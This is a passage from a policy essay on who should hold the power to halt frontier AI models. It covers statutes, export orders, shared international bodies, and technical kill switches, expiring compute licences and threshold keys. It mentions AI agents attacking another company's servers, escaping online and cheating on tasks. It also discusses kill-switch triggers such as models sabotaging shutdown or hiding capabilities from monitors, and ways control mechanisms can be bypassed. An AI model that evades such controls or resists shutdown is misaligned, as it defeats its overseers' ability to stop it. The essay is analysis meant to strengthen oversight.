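But a good relationship now is a poor reason to leave the later terms unsettled. Meta's board has existed for six years and still depends on Meta choosing to renew its funding. A developer that likes its evaluator today could sign a two-year agreement, pay the full fee into escrow, and promise not to end access early unless an arbitrator finds misconduct. The evaluator could still agree to protect trade secrets and to show the developer its findings before publishing them. These terms would burden the developer very little while the two get along. If the developer refuses them even then, outsiders should assume that it will keep the evaluator only as long as it can tolerate the findings.

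## Giving the decision to a government

A statute does not need the developer's agreement, whereas a contract, a certificate article or an evaluator's terms of access all need it at some point. If Congress gives an agency the power to stop models, the agency can use that power on a developer that never promised anything.

A statute also covers the developer's competitors. In the earlier game between two developers, each gained by racing, whatever the other did. Suppose a new law lowers a developer's payoff from racing by 2 points on average, given the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught.

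| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Developer races** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each developer now does better by slowing down, whatever its rival does. With these payoffs, any average penalty above 1 has the same effect. Neither developer has to trust the other, as long as both expect someone to enforce the law.

The developer can't revoke a statute on its own. It can lobby for repeal, but it must persuade Congress and usually the president. Officials can have powers that a council with a contract lacks, such as subpoenas, inspections and fines that don't depend on anyone having suffered a loss. In the inequality *pL + R ≥ B*, inspections raise p, fines raise L, and restraining rivals lowers B.

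These advantages come from legal force, and much of what the US government did about new models in 2026 had none.

### Reviews, requests and orders

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) describes a voluntary framework in which developers engage with the government before releasing a model. The government gets 30 days to review it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

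Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. The final order has no licensing or pre-clearance requirement. The White House said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, according to Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026), in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

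An executive order directs federal agencies. It can't create duties for private companies unless a statute gives the president that power, and this order creates none. A developer can skip the review, or go through it and launch on day 31 whatever the reviewers found, so the government is informed and at most consulted.

The White House has also asked OpenAI to limit a release. Such a request has no legal force, so any limit OpenAI accepted was voluntary. It still puts pressure on a company, because the government buys AI services, controls exports and can open investigations. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may try to persuade a private company but may not threaten it in order to suppress speech. It can be hard to tell persuasion from a threat in a private phone call, and a company that gives in has no official decision to appeal.

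On June 12, ten days after the administration signed the voluntary order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a compulsory one. It was an "is informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence for certain exports. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

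Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identifies two legal grounds for the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation, section 744.22, covers exports that might help foreign military intelligence. In his letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report summarised by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Anthropic said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

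Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the company cut off Americans too because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The department later authorised release to specific trusted partners. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called an 18-day standoff.

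This was the year's clearest transfer of control. The government decided, the models went offline around the world, and Anthropic could not lawfully restore foreigners' access until the government allowed it. But export law was a poor tool for the job, because it regulates who receives a technology, not whether the technology is safe. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, it could have kept serving Americans without fixing the flawed safeguards. A licence rule for foreigners also would not have stopped American staff from training the next model.

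It is also uncertain whether export law reaches this far. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export law because the government was targeting the mere use of a model. A customer who types questions into a chatbot receives answers but not the model's weights. The withdrawal left the question unsettled.

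The procedure had few safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). The 2018 act also exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual rules for challenging an agency in court. Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

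### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, proposed a statutory process for emergencies. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the power to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing, at American cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. CISA would update these definitions every year. A developer that kept a very capable model to itself would apparently fall outside the bill.

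Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The list doesn't include halting a training run. CISA would have to issue binding rules on these capabilities within 90 days of the law's enactment, but would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown.

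The secretary's emergency power depends on a "covered incident", which means one of the following:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- A model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
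- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights.

The last trigger is very broad. An agent that cheats on a coding task is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and models do this regularly. But the bill allows an emergency order only after an incident has happened. Evidence that a model is likely to cause a disaster next week would not be enough, although CISA could write rules requiring companies to be ready to act on such evidence.

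The incident must also occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and one of the models involved was unreleased, so Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) suggested that the bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a government lawyer could argue that an agent that has broken into another company's servers is no longer in one. It would be better to settle this in the bill's text before an emergency occurs.

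The secretary may order action in proportion to the danger once she has found that a covered incident has occurred and has consulted the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The bill's graduated measures range from slowing a model down or disabling one capability to suspending it, shutting it down fully, or moving customers to an earlier version. When CISA writes its rules, it must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, since a hospital or power company might depend on the model.

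The company would still carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency explained that Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers and no universal switch. The company would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and operating records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. CISA would then have to verify this through an audit, inspection or other forensic review. A manager who told an engineer to wait before ending the job would be breaking federal law.

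A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill does not make orders expire or set out what a company must show before it can restart the model.

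Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. By the earlier estimate, a developer might still earn more in six weeks by ignoring the order. But the attorney general could also ask a federal judge for "appropriate relief", such as an injunction, and executives who defied one would risk punishment for contempt.

One clause in the bill could weaken all of this by exempting violations caused by a technical defect that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed during an emergency, as OpenAI's automatic stop did in September, could plausibly call the failure a technical defect, repair it four weeks later and owe nothing.

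The copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting date of July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Critics quoted below nevertheless see the bill as a hasty reaction to the attack. The bill, H.R. 9917, is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

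### What Amodei has asked for

Amodei has proposed powers that would apply before an emergency. In June he compared advanced models to aircraft and based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release based on the results. Amodei wanted to limit this power to those four risks and to add protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

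The comparison with aircraft obscures an important choice about what happens if the government does nothing. An airliner can't carry passengers until the agency has certified it, so without a decision it stays on the ground. Under Amodei's text, the government can block a model after finding an unacceptable risk, but if it doesn't act, the release seems to go ahead once testing is done.

On November 30 Amodei went much further. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he proposed requiring developers to assess risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and letting regulators block training and internal use as well as release. There would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The agency would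 also set capability thresholds and could stop a developer from passing one without matching improvements in safety. Amodei preferred this to a cap on computing power, but he did not say where any threshold should be.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | June proposal | November proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Can halt a released model | Can block or reverse it | Can block it |
| Internal use | Apparently outside | Not mentioned | Can block it |
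| Training | Apparently outside | Not mentioned | Can block it |
| Trigger | An incident that has occurred | Unacceptable risk in four areas | Unacceptable risk, or a capability threshold passed without matching safety |
| Who judges | Secretary of homeland security | Government, using outside tests | Regulators |

The November version would cover the places where the trouble of 2026 began. It would also require much more of the regulator, which would have to know what is happening inside each company and decide whether a half-trained model is too dangerous to keep training.

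Anthropic's conduct shows why a developer might ask for such a law. The company plans to try a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to improve later ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). That is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants Congress to impose on everybody. The game predicts this difference for a company that would accept a long delay only if its rivals had to accept it too, though it could also be hypocrisy.

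### Abuse of the power

A government that can switch off a company's main product can use that power to pressure the company on other matters. A secretary who wanted the company to drop a lawsuit or build a surveillance tool might only need to mention a shutdown. The broad trigger in the Kill Switch Act would make it easy to find a pretext, and a company that won in court months later would already have lost customers.

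Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls a mandated kill switch "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, which quotes him, also describes a 2010 proposal for an emergency "internet kill switch", which its supporters abandoned partly because of worries about free speech.

Amodei shares some of this fear. He wrote in June that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully "to either governments or companies", and that each needs checks. He therefore wants government to share control of AI rather than have all of it. He also suggested that judges or a legal review panel might hold an off switch for the government's autonomous weapons.

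A government with the power to stop a model can deny it to everyone, and officials can abuse that power to punish a company or help its rival. Custody of the weights would also let officials run the model themselves, for surveillance or war, and no company could refuse. Most of the feared scenarios about AI and tyranny depend on the government having custody. A statute can give the government the power to stop a model while prohibiting it from holding the weights.

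The other reply is that the government already has a version of this power, with fewer limits than the Kill Switch Act would set. In June, one department turned off two models by sending a letter to one company. The Act would at least require consultation and a report to Congress, and allow a challenge in an appeals court. It would be better with more limits. A statutory form of the example pledge might read: "The agency may halt any training or use of a model that independent tests show to pose an unacceptable risk in one of four listed areas. It must publish its reasons within seven days. The halt ends after 60 days unless a court extends it."

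Under the time limit, a dangerous model could restart if the court were slow or the judge did not follow the evidence. But a company halted unjustly would know when the halt had to end, and officials would have to defend their reasons to a judge they didn't appoint.

### Skill and speed

Thierer also thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could act immediately to deal with cyber intrusions and similar problems. He is right about the timing. OpenAI can now cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of deciding to, but under the Kill Switch Act a company has 15 days to report an incident, and the secretary must then consult two other officials before giving an order. Agents that attack another company overnight would finish long before that order.

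A law can still help with the first 35 seconds by requiring every large developer to have a working switch, which no federal law does now. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complaining that the industry has "a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal". The government's order matters more in the days that follow, when the developer wants to restart and someone has to decide whether the repair is good enough.

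The export controls show that the government can act quickly, but they give less reason to trust its skill. According to Anthropic, the warning came from researchers at Amazon, and the order restricted access by nationality, which had nothing to do with the flaw. An agency with its own testers might have told Anthropic to disable Fable 5's cybersecurity functions until the company had repaired the safeguards.

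Amodei proposes letting the government license private organisations to do the testing. This would help with expertise, but the rules about who chooses and pays the testers would matter as much as they do for voluntary evaluators. Mowshowitz doubts that required risk reports would restrain a company that set out to game them, and he asks how the tests and audits would be enforced.

Thierer also worries that rules create "a sort of false baseline of safety". Companies that used to compete on safety would meet the legal minimum and stop there. This worry is probably partly justified, since a company can point to its certificate when something goes wrong. Amodei would address it by keeping ordinary negligence law, so that a company that follows the rules can still have to pay for harm it carelessly causes.

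### Developers in other countries

Thierer says, "American law does not govern Chinese systems or global systems." He points to commercial drones, where American regulators imposed years of approvals while China regulated more loosely and came to dominate the market.

The gap is smaller for companies that want American customers, because the Kill Switch Act makes no exception for foreign firms. A Chinese developer that sold enough access to a large model would meet the same definition as OpenAI. But the definition does little to address foreign models whose weights anyone can download, and it does not address models that a foreign government keeps for itself.

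How much the wait matters depends on how far ahead American developers are. WPXI reported that Amodei puts their lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The wait would equal between a sixth of that lead (60 days out of 12 months) and half of it (90 days out of 6 months). The real loss should be smaller, because the developer could keep selling the new model and using it for safety work during the wait. But the wait would apply to each much more capable model, so a country that released two a year could lose the time twice.

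Amodei would offset the delay by widening the lead over China. He wants Congress to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and to end remote access from China to data centres abroad. His requests for a slowdown at home and for export restrictions therefore depend on each other. If China gets around the restrictions, the argument for slowing down gets weaker, and developers who dislike the rules will point this out.

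### A government that does nothing

A government's power to stop models is of little use if officials are unwilling to use it. Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary "shall" write rules requiring shutdown capability, but she only "may" order a shutdown. American courts rarely second-guess an official's decision not to use such a power. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing lethal injection asked a court to make the Food and Drug Administration act against the drugs involved. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce.

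This is a realistic concern under the present administration. According to InfoCom, Trump has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules and has played down wider worries about AI. The June order on voluntary review became weaker after industry leaders objected. The same companies could lobby a secretary who is considering a shutdown, with far more money at stake.

Congress could reverse the default and bar models from launching until the agency approves them. Industry would then want the agency to be active and well staffed, since delay would hurt developers instead of the public. But safe models would be delayed too. Amodei complains in the same June essay that new drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and an AI model that waited even one year would be obsolete.

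An easier safeguard would be for Congress to let a state attorney general ask a judge for the same halt, on the same evidence, when the agency does not act. If the federal government is the only authority and its leaders aren't interested in acting, no one else can stop a developer. Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from adding new duties on audits and incident reporting, but one of its two sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stronger state laws.

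### A body shared by several governments

Sharing the power among governments could answer two of these objections, because no single government could abuse it and more countries would be under the same rules. Amodei has proposed a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their safety rules, share chips and deny them to adversaries. Cooperation between the United States and China has gone no further than a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline, but it gives neither government any control.

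Each country in his coalition would retain "full authority over its own affairs", so the United States would still decide whether to halt an American model. A body that could halt it without American consent would need some other source of force.

An international body can't send police to a data centre in Texas, so Congress would have to make that body's orders enforceable in American courts. Signing a treaty may not be enough. In 2006 a federal appeals court considered pesticide exemptions decided by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer. It held that the decisions were political commitments, not law that American judges could enforce.

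A joint veto that works through national law has a precedent. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together, through what became the company Urenco. A committee of the three governments oversees it and must agree unanimously on matters such as transferring the technology to other countries. But those governments helped create the company, so they didn't have to take control from private owners worth a trillion dollars.

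Control over supplies could also help enforce orders. The most advanced AI chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, so other members of a coalition would have leverage even over the United States. They might delay chip shipments to a country whose government let its developers ignore a halt. But this is a blunt threat, and it would not affect the chips a developer already has.

Without a force to back it up, an international body can only inspect and complain. The International Atomic Energy Agency can find that a country has broken its nuclear commitments and report it to the United Nations Security Council, but it can't shut down a reactor. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in December 2002 and announced the next month that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

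How often a shared body used its power would depend on its voting rule. Suppose three governments judge each model independently and vote on whether to halt it. Each has an 80% chance of voting to halt a dangerous model and a 10% chance of voting to halt a safe one.

| Votes needed for a halt | Chance of halting a dangerous model | Chance of halting a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |
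| Two of three | 90% | 2.8% |
| Any one | 99% | 27% |

Requiring all three governments to agree to a halt would let half of the dangerous models through, and letting any one of them order a halt would block more than a quarter of the safe ones. Requiring two of the three to agree would keep both kinds of error fairly low. Real governments would be less independent than this assumes, since allies share intelligence and may make the same mistakes. A government might also vote to halt a safe model simply because a foreign company owns it.

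Governments are wary of majority voting for that reason. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign even a non-binding declaration on AI. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance. If the United States joined a body with the power to halt models, it would probably insist on a veto like its veto in the Security Council, and the body's orders would then apply to an American developer only when Washington agreed.

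## Shutdown switches and keys held by outsiders

When a council, court or agency orders a halt, someone has to stop the machines. In every version of the example pledge so far, that person works for the developer or a cloud company and could stall or refuse. Engineers can also build systems that carry out the outside body's decision without that person's help.

### What stopping a model involves

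A single switch that shuts off an AI system completely is "more of an aspiration than a reality", according to Mark Nitzberg, who runs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and is quoted in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* The same weights can be used to answer customers, run staff experiments and drive agents on other companies' computers all at once, so a complete shutdown takes several steps.

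A developer can cut off users by turning off its app and the paid API that other firms' software relies on. Anthropic did this in June, when the export order led it to disable two models. This method is quick, but it doesn't stop the developer from using the models internally.

The developer must also end the jobs that customers never see, such as training runs, evaluations and agents partway through long tasks. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused *inference* (running a model to produce output) in its research clusters for frontier runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload to decide which were safe.

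An agent may hold *credentials*, the passwords and digital tokens that let it into other systems. Ending the agent's job cuts it off from the model, but a program it started on someone else's server keeps running, and a second agent could use the same password. Somebody also has to cancel each credential, which for an outside system may require help from that system's owner.

If the software controls fail, people can cut the power or the network. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", because it only means unplugging a cable. He considers a worldwide cut-off almost impossible. One reason, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, is that large models run across data centres built to have no single point of failure, and the developer may not control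 all of them. Other customers may also have work on the same machines.

Finally, the developer has to secure every copy of the weights. These include checkpoints (copies that training software saves as it runs), backups, copies at cloud companies, and versions adapted for particular customers. If someone who wants to restore the model can reach one usable copy, the other steps will only have delayed them.

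### OpenAI's halt system

On November 9, 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for halting research runs in 35 seconds. The system tracks every research workload that uses a model, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds* describes how the switch works. When a researcher starts a job, its code gets an ID from Control Room. Each time the job needs model output, it sends that ID to the *inference engine*, the model running on its chips, and the engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitoring system marks the ID as terminated in Control Room, and the engine then rejects any further requests from that job.

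The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the engines handle too many requests to check permission for each one. They store recent permissions briefly instead, so a terminated job can keep using an old permission until it expires. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

Raj reported that OpenAI put the check in the engine because researchers' own code is too scattered and changes too often to hold a critical safeguard. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a job's code may keep running after termination, but it gets nothing more from the model. Control Room also *fails closed*, so if it breaks down or an attacker disables it, the engines refuse every request until it recovers. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that this rule applied first to research on frontier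 models and OpenAI would extend it to other research within days.

The 35 seconds start only once someone has decided to stop the job. In the September incident, an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query to the outside chatbot, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Stan. Ending the run took about two and a half hours more. Control Room would have removed the technical part of that delay, but not the time people spent deciding what to do. An AI monitor can now order a stop without waiting for a person, The Insider reports. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published independent test results, how often it has used the system, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

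An outside council could use much of this system as it stands. If OpenAI let the council terminate jobs, the council's orders would take effect within 35 seconds without any engineer's agreement. The obvious candidate for this role is the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can already halt releases.

But OpenAI would still issue the IDs, so a researcher could register the halted work as a new job. Jobs that involve agents need an approved safety case, but OpenAI runs that process too. It also controls the engine's software and could remove the check. The company constantly looks for models running outside Control Room, but outsiders must rely on its own reports of what it finds. Anthropic's Jack Clark raised this problem in September, when he told the BBC that most labs have ways to stop their systems and asked whether a third party should be able to verify the switch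 (Constantin, 2026, *AI kill switches may need to be mandatory*).

A switch that only the developer holds may also go unused. Vermeer told Hall that companies' incentives "are just not aligned to use a kill switch", because stopping would lose them money and let competitors get ahead. The pauses of 2026 suggest that he overstates this a little, but both companies kept serving their customers during them.

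Nvidia's Sentry, announced on September 28, is meant to stop AI agents from tampering with their own controls. Nvidia says Sentry watches agents from a separate processor and can quarantine one within milliseconds, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With Microsoft, Anthropic, Palantir On Board*. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, had asked for hardware shutdown switches a year earlier. He argued that safety software assumes people can still shut the models down, and he wanted to make sure they could because "the models are really devious", TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reported. The company that runs the agents sets Sentry's limits, so Sentry strengthens that company's control over its agents without giving outsiders any power over the company.

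### Stop orders, expiring approvals and encrypted weights

The simplest way to give a council a shutdown switch is a signed *stop order*. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The developer's inference engines, or the cloud company's machines, would store the council's public key and end any job named in a validly signed order. However, the order works only if it arrives, so a developer could keep the model running by disconnecting the receiver.

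*Expiring approval* reverses this by making the system stop unless the council regularly renews its permission. A developer that blocks the council's messages therefore shuts down its own model. Nitzberg described a version to Hall in which every chip in a data centre must receive a message from the authorities each minute or stop operating. A computer would have to send these messages, since there would be more than half a million a year, and people would intervene only to stop them.

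*Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a slower version. The outside body signs a *compute licence* that gives a chip a computing budget and an expiry date. The chip, or its built-in software, checks the signature and counts its use against the budget without contacting anyone. People decide only at each renewal, and the chip enforces the limit continuously. The budget is useful alongside the expiry date because a chip without a network connection can't easily confirm the date but can count its own operations.

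If each licence lasts seven days and the council decides at a random moment that a model should stop, the licence will take three and a half days to expire on average, and seven at most. That is far too slow for an agent that is attacking another company, but it may be fast enough for a model that has just done badly on an alignment test. Shorter licences reduce the wait but must be renewed more often, which creates more chances for an accidental lapse.

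In the third design, *encrypted weights*, the developer stores the weights only in encrypted form, and the council controls the decryption key. A chip receives the key only after proving that it is an approved type running approved software. The council can prevent any new start by withholding the key. But once a chip has the key, the model can keep running until the machine restarts, so this design alone is closer to a veto than to stop power. Engineers could program the chip to erase the key after a set time and request it again, which would add expiring approval.

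| Design | If the council does nothing | If the developer cuts the connection | Time from decision to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop order | The model keeps running | The model keeps running | Seconds, if the order arrives |
| Expiring approval | The model stops when the licence ends | The model stops when the licence ends | Up to the time left on the licence |
| Encrypted weights | No new copy can start | No new copy can start | At the next restart |

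The first column matters most for a part-time council that is short of information and afraid of blame, because such a council will often do nothing. Under stop orders, every model then keeps running, but under expiring approval every model stops, so the developer has to bring the council evidence, as it would under a veto. A council can also have both powers, so that if the developer blocks an emergency stop order, the licence still runs out within the week.

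### Splitting a key among five people

All three designs depend on a secret key, and *Resourced Authority* treats whoever holds the licence-signing key as the real governing authority. A single keyholder could take a bribe, lose the key or fall ill. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a key among *n* people so that any *k* of them can recover it, but *k* − 1 of them learn nothing about it.

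The method rests on a fact from school algebra. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and *k* points determine a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. Shamir's scheme hides the secret *s* as the constant term of a polynomial whose other coefficients are random:

*f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹*

The first person receives *f*(1), the second receives *f*(2), and so on. The secret is *f*(0), which nobody receives. After every calculation, the scheme keeps only the remainder from dividing by a fixed prime number, so the size of a share gives no hint about the secret.

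For a council of five in which any three can act, *k* is 3. If the secret is 5, the prime is 17, and the random coefficients are 4 and 2, then *f(x)* = 5 + 4*x* + 2*x*². This makes *f*(1) 11 and *f*(2) 21, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 17. The five shares are 11, 4, 1, 2 and 7.

Three members can recover the secret with a standard formula for finding a polynomial's value from known points. For members 1, 2 and 3, the formula is 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3) = 33 − 12 + 1 = 22, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 17. Members 2, 3 and 4 would use 6*f*(2) − 8*f*(3) + 3*f*(4) = 24 − 8 + 6 = 22, so they also recover 5.

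If only members 1 and 2 cooperate, they can calculate 33 − 12 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 17, so they know the secret is 4 plus member 3's share. But that share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16, and so is the secret. A faster computer would not help them, because their two shares contain no information about the secret. Real systems use the same method with primes of nearly 80 digits.

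Suppose the safety council in the example pledge has five keyholders, and three must approve each licence. Three refusals then block a model, because only two members are left to sign. An absent member has the same effect as one who refuses, so the council must also be able to gather three signatures when it wants to. If each keyholder is reachable 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of reaching at least three is

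0.95⁵ + 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05 + 10 × 0.95³ × 0.05² ≈ 0.774 + 0.204 + 0.021 ≈ 99.9%

The next table compares this rule with others. For the last column, suppose that a developer pressures all five keyholders to sign a licence they think unsafe, and that each has a 10% chance of giving in.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that block | Chance of reaching enough keyholders | Chance that enough give in |
|---|---|---|---|
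| 2 of 5 | 4 | 99.997% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 97.7% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 77.4% | 0.001% |

Requiring three of five keyholders to approve each renewal looks sensible. Under a unanimous rule, nearly a quarter of renewals would fail because someone couldn't be reached, and the developer would soon demand a way to bypass the council.

If the licence must be renewed every week and each renewal succeeds about 99.9% of the time, the chance of at least one accidental lapse in a year is about 6%. If the members can try on two separate days before the licence ends, and their absences on the two days are unrelated, the chance falls to about 1 in 14,000 a year. Real absences are less independent, since all five members might attend the same conference or lose service in the same outage.

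A rule that requires every keyholder to act fails if one of them loses a key. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research needed all three of its election trustees to decrypt the votes for its leadership. One trustee lost his key, so nobody could read the result and the association had to hold the election again. It changed the rule to require only two of the three trustees.

ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of domain names, has had more success. It can use the master key that protects the system only when at least three of a site's seven keyholders attend. In February 2020 it postponed a signing by four days because a safe would not open. Internet users didn't notice, because each signing produces signatures well before anyone needs them. A safety council could likewise renew licences early.

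When three members pool their shares under secret sharing, whoever combines them sees the whole key and can keep it. If that is the developer, it in effect no longer needs the council's consent. For licences, the members can instead use *threshold signatures*, in which each keyholder uses their own share to produce part of a signature. The parts combine into one valid signature, so nobody ever has to assemble the complete key. The keyholders should also generate the key jointly, since a developer that created it and handed out the shares could keep the original.

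### Chips that check before they run a model

If the weights are encrypted, the keyholders need to send the decryption key somewhere the developer can't read it. *Confidential computing* is meant to provide this by running a program in a sealed area of the chip, where the computer's owner can't read the data. The chip also signs an *attestation*, a statement of which software it is running, using a private key that the manufacturer built in. The keyholders compare the attestation with a list of approved software, then send the decryption key in a form that only that chip can open.

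This technology is already on sale. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) names Nvidia's H100 as the first graphics processor (the main kind of AI chip) to offer it, and compares it to digital rights management, the locks that film and music companies put on their files. Companies can use the technology to protect weights from thieves and from a cloud company's staff. In the council's case, it would have to protect the weights from the company that made the model.

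A developer that has the chips in its own building can attack them more easily than a distant thief can. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors using less than $1,000 of equipment. It also undermined the attestations of Nvidia's confidential chips. The attack needs physical access, which Intel and AMD don't promise to protect against. A council that wants to rely on such chips should therefore have them kept in a data centre that the developer's staff can't enter unsupervised. It must also trust Nvidia, because every chip's attestation depends on the manufacturer's keys.

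*Hardware-enabled mechanisms* go further by building the rules into the chips. The most ambitious proposal is *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) was an early memo on the idea. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of a three-part report for ARIA, a British government research agency.

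*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a flexHEG in which each powerful chip would sit in a tamper-proof box with a small second processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. The second processor could count operations, check licences and block a job that went over an agreed limit. It could also prove what the chip had done without revealing the developer's methods, so rival companies or countries could accept the same system.

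*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes an open-source design with rules that people can update as technology changes, which would help if the original rules were written too early. But whoever approves the updates can loosen the rules on every chip at once, so the key for updates needs at least as much protection as the key for licences.

FlexHEGs are still a proposal. A full version would need new chips, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would keep running for years with limited guarantees or none. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends simpler measures in the meantime, including licences that a chip can check offline. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments require new chips to prove their location in order to work. This would make it harder to move a halted model to new chips in a country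 where the council has no authority, but it would not affect older chips.

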